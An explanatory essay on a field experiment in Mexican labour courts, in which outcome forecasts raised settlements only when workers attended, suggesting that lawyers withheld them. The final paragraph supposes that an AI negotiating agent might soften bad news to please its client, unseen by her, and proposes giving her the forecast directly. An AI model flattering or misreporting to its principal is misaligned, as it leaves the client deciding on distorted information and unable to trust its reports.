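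The researchers had built the model from thousands of finished cases. It used facts from the initial filing, such as the worker's wage, hours and years in the job, to predict how the case would end and how much the worker would collect. In randomly chosen cases, the researchers gave the people at the hearing a one-page forecast, and an assistant spent about five minutes explaining it.

In the first phase, the forecast raised the share of cases that settled that day from 6% to about 11%. In a second phase at other hearings, the increase was a similar 4 points, just short of statistical significance. The lawyers were almost always there, but the workers attended only 18% of the time. The forecast raised same-day settlement by about 13 percentage points across the two phases when the worker attended, but had practically no effect when only the lawyer was there.

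After 42 months, the forecast still made no difference to settlement in cases where the worker had been absent, while the increase in the other cases was still about 11 points. An absent worker can't easily agree to a deal on the spot, but might have settled later if the lawyer had passed the forecast on. Sadka and colleagues therefore infer that the lawyers kept the information to themselves.

The lawyers had reasons to do so. Private lawyers usually took 30% of whatever the worker recovered, and many had more than 30 cases at once. A lawyer with that many cases can risk losing some while waiting for a large award, but a worker who has just lost her job has one case and needs money now. The effect appeared only among workers with private lawyers, which fits this explanation, although few workers in the study had public ones.

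The researchers randomised the forecast but not attendance, and workers who come to hearings may differ from those who stay away. But among cases that got no forecast, attendance made little difference to whether they eventually settled. A leaflet that only advertised the court's free conciliation service had no effect, so the contents of the forecast seem to have mattered.

In a third phase, the researchers gave forecasts to dismissed workers who had come to the court for advice but had not yet sued. Within two months, 39% of those without a forecast had settled, and the forecast raised this by about 6 percentage points. It lowered the workers' average stated estimate of their chances only from 89% to 83%, still far above the historical record. Perhaps a small loss of confidence was enough to persuade people who were already close to settling.

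Most of the extra settlements seem to have replaced cases the workers would otherwise have lost. The average amount workers collected did not change significantly, but a measure that gives more weight to small recoveries improved when the worker had been present. Treated workers in the third phase were also less likely to report trouble paying for food or basic services.

An AI agent doesn't take a share of the award, so it lacks the Mexican lawyers' motive for keeping quiet. But it may soften bad news to please its client, and the client can't tell from the final deal whether that happened. The supplier should therefore get the blind forecast directly, not through her negotiating agent, in its original wording and before she sets a limit. If she has already told her agent to accept nothing below $75,000, an accurate forecast that only the agent sees may have no effect.
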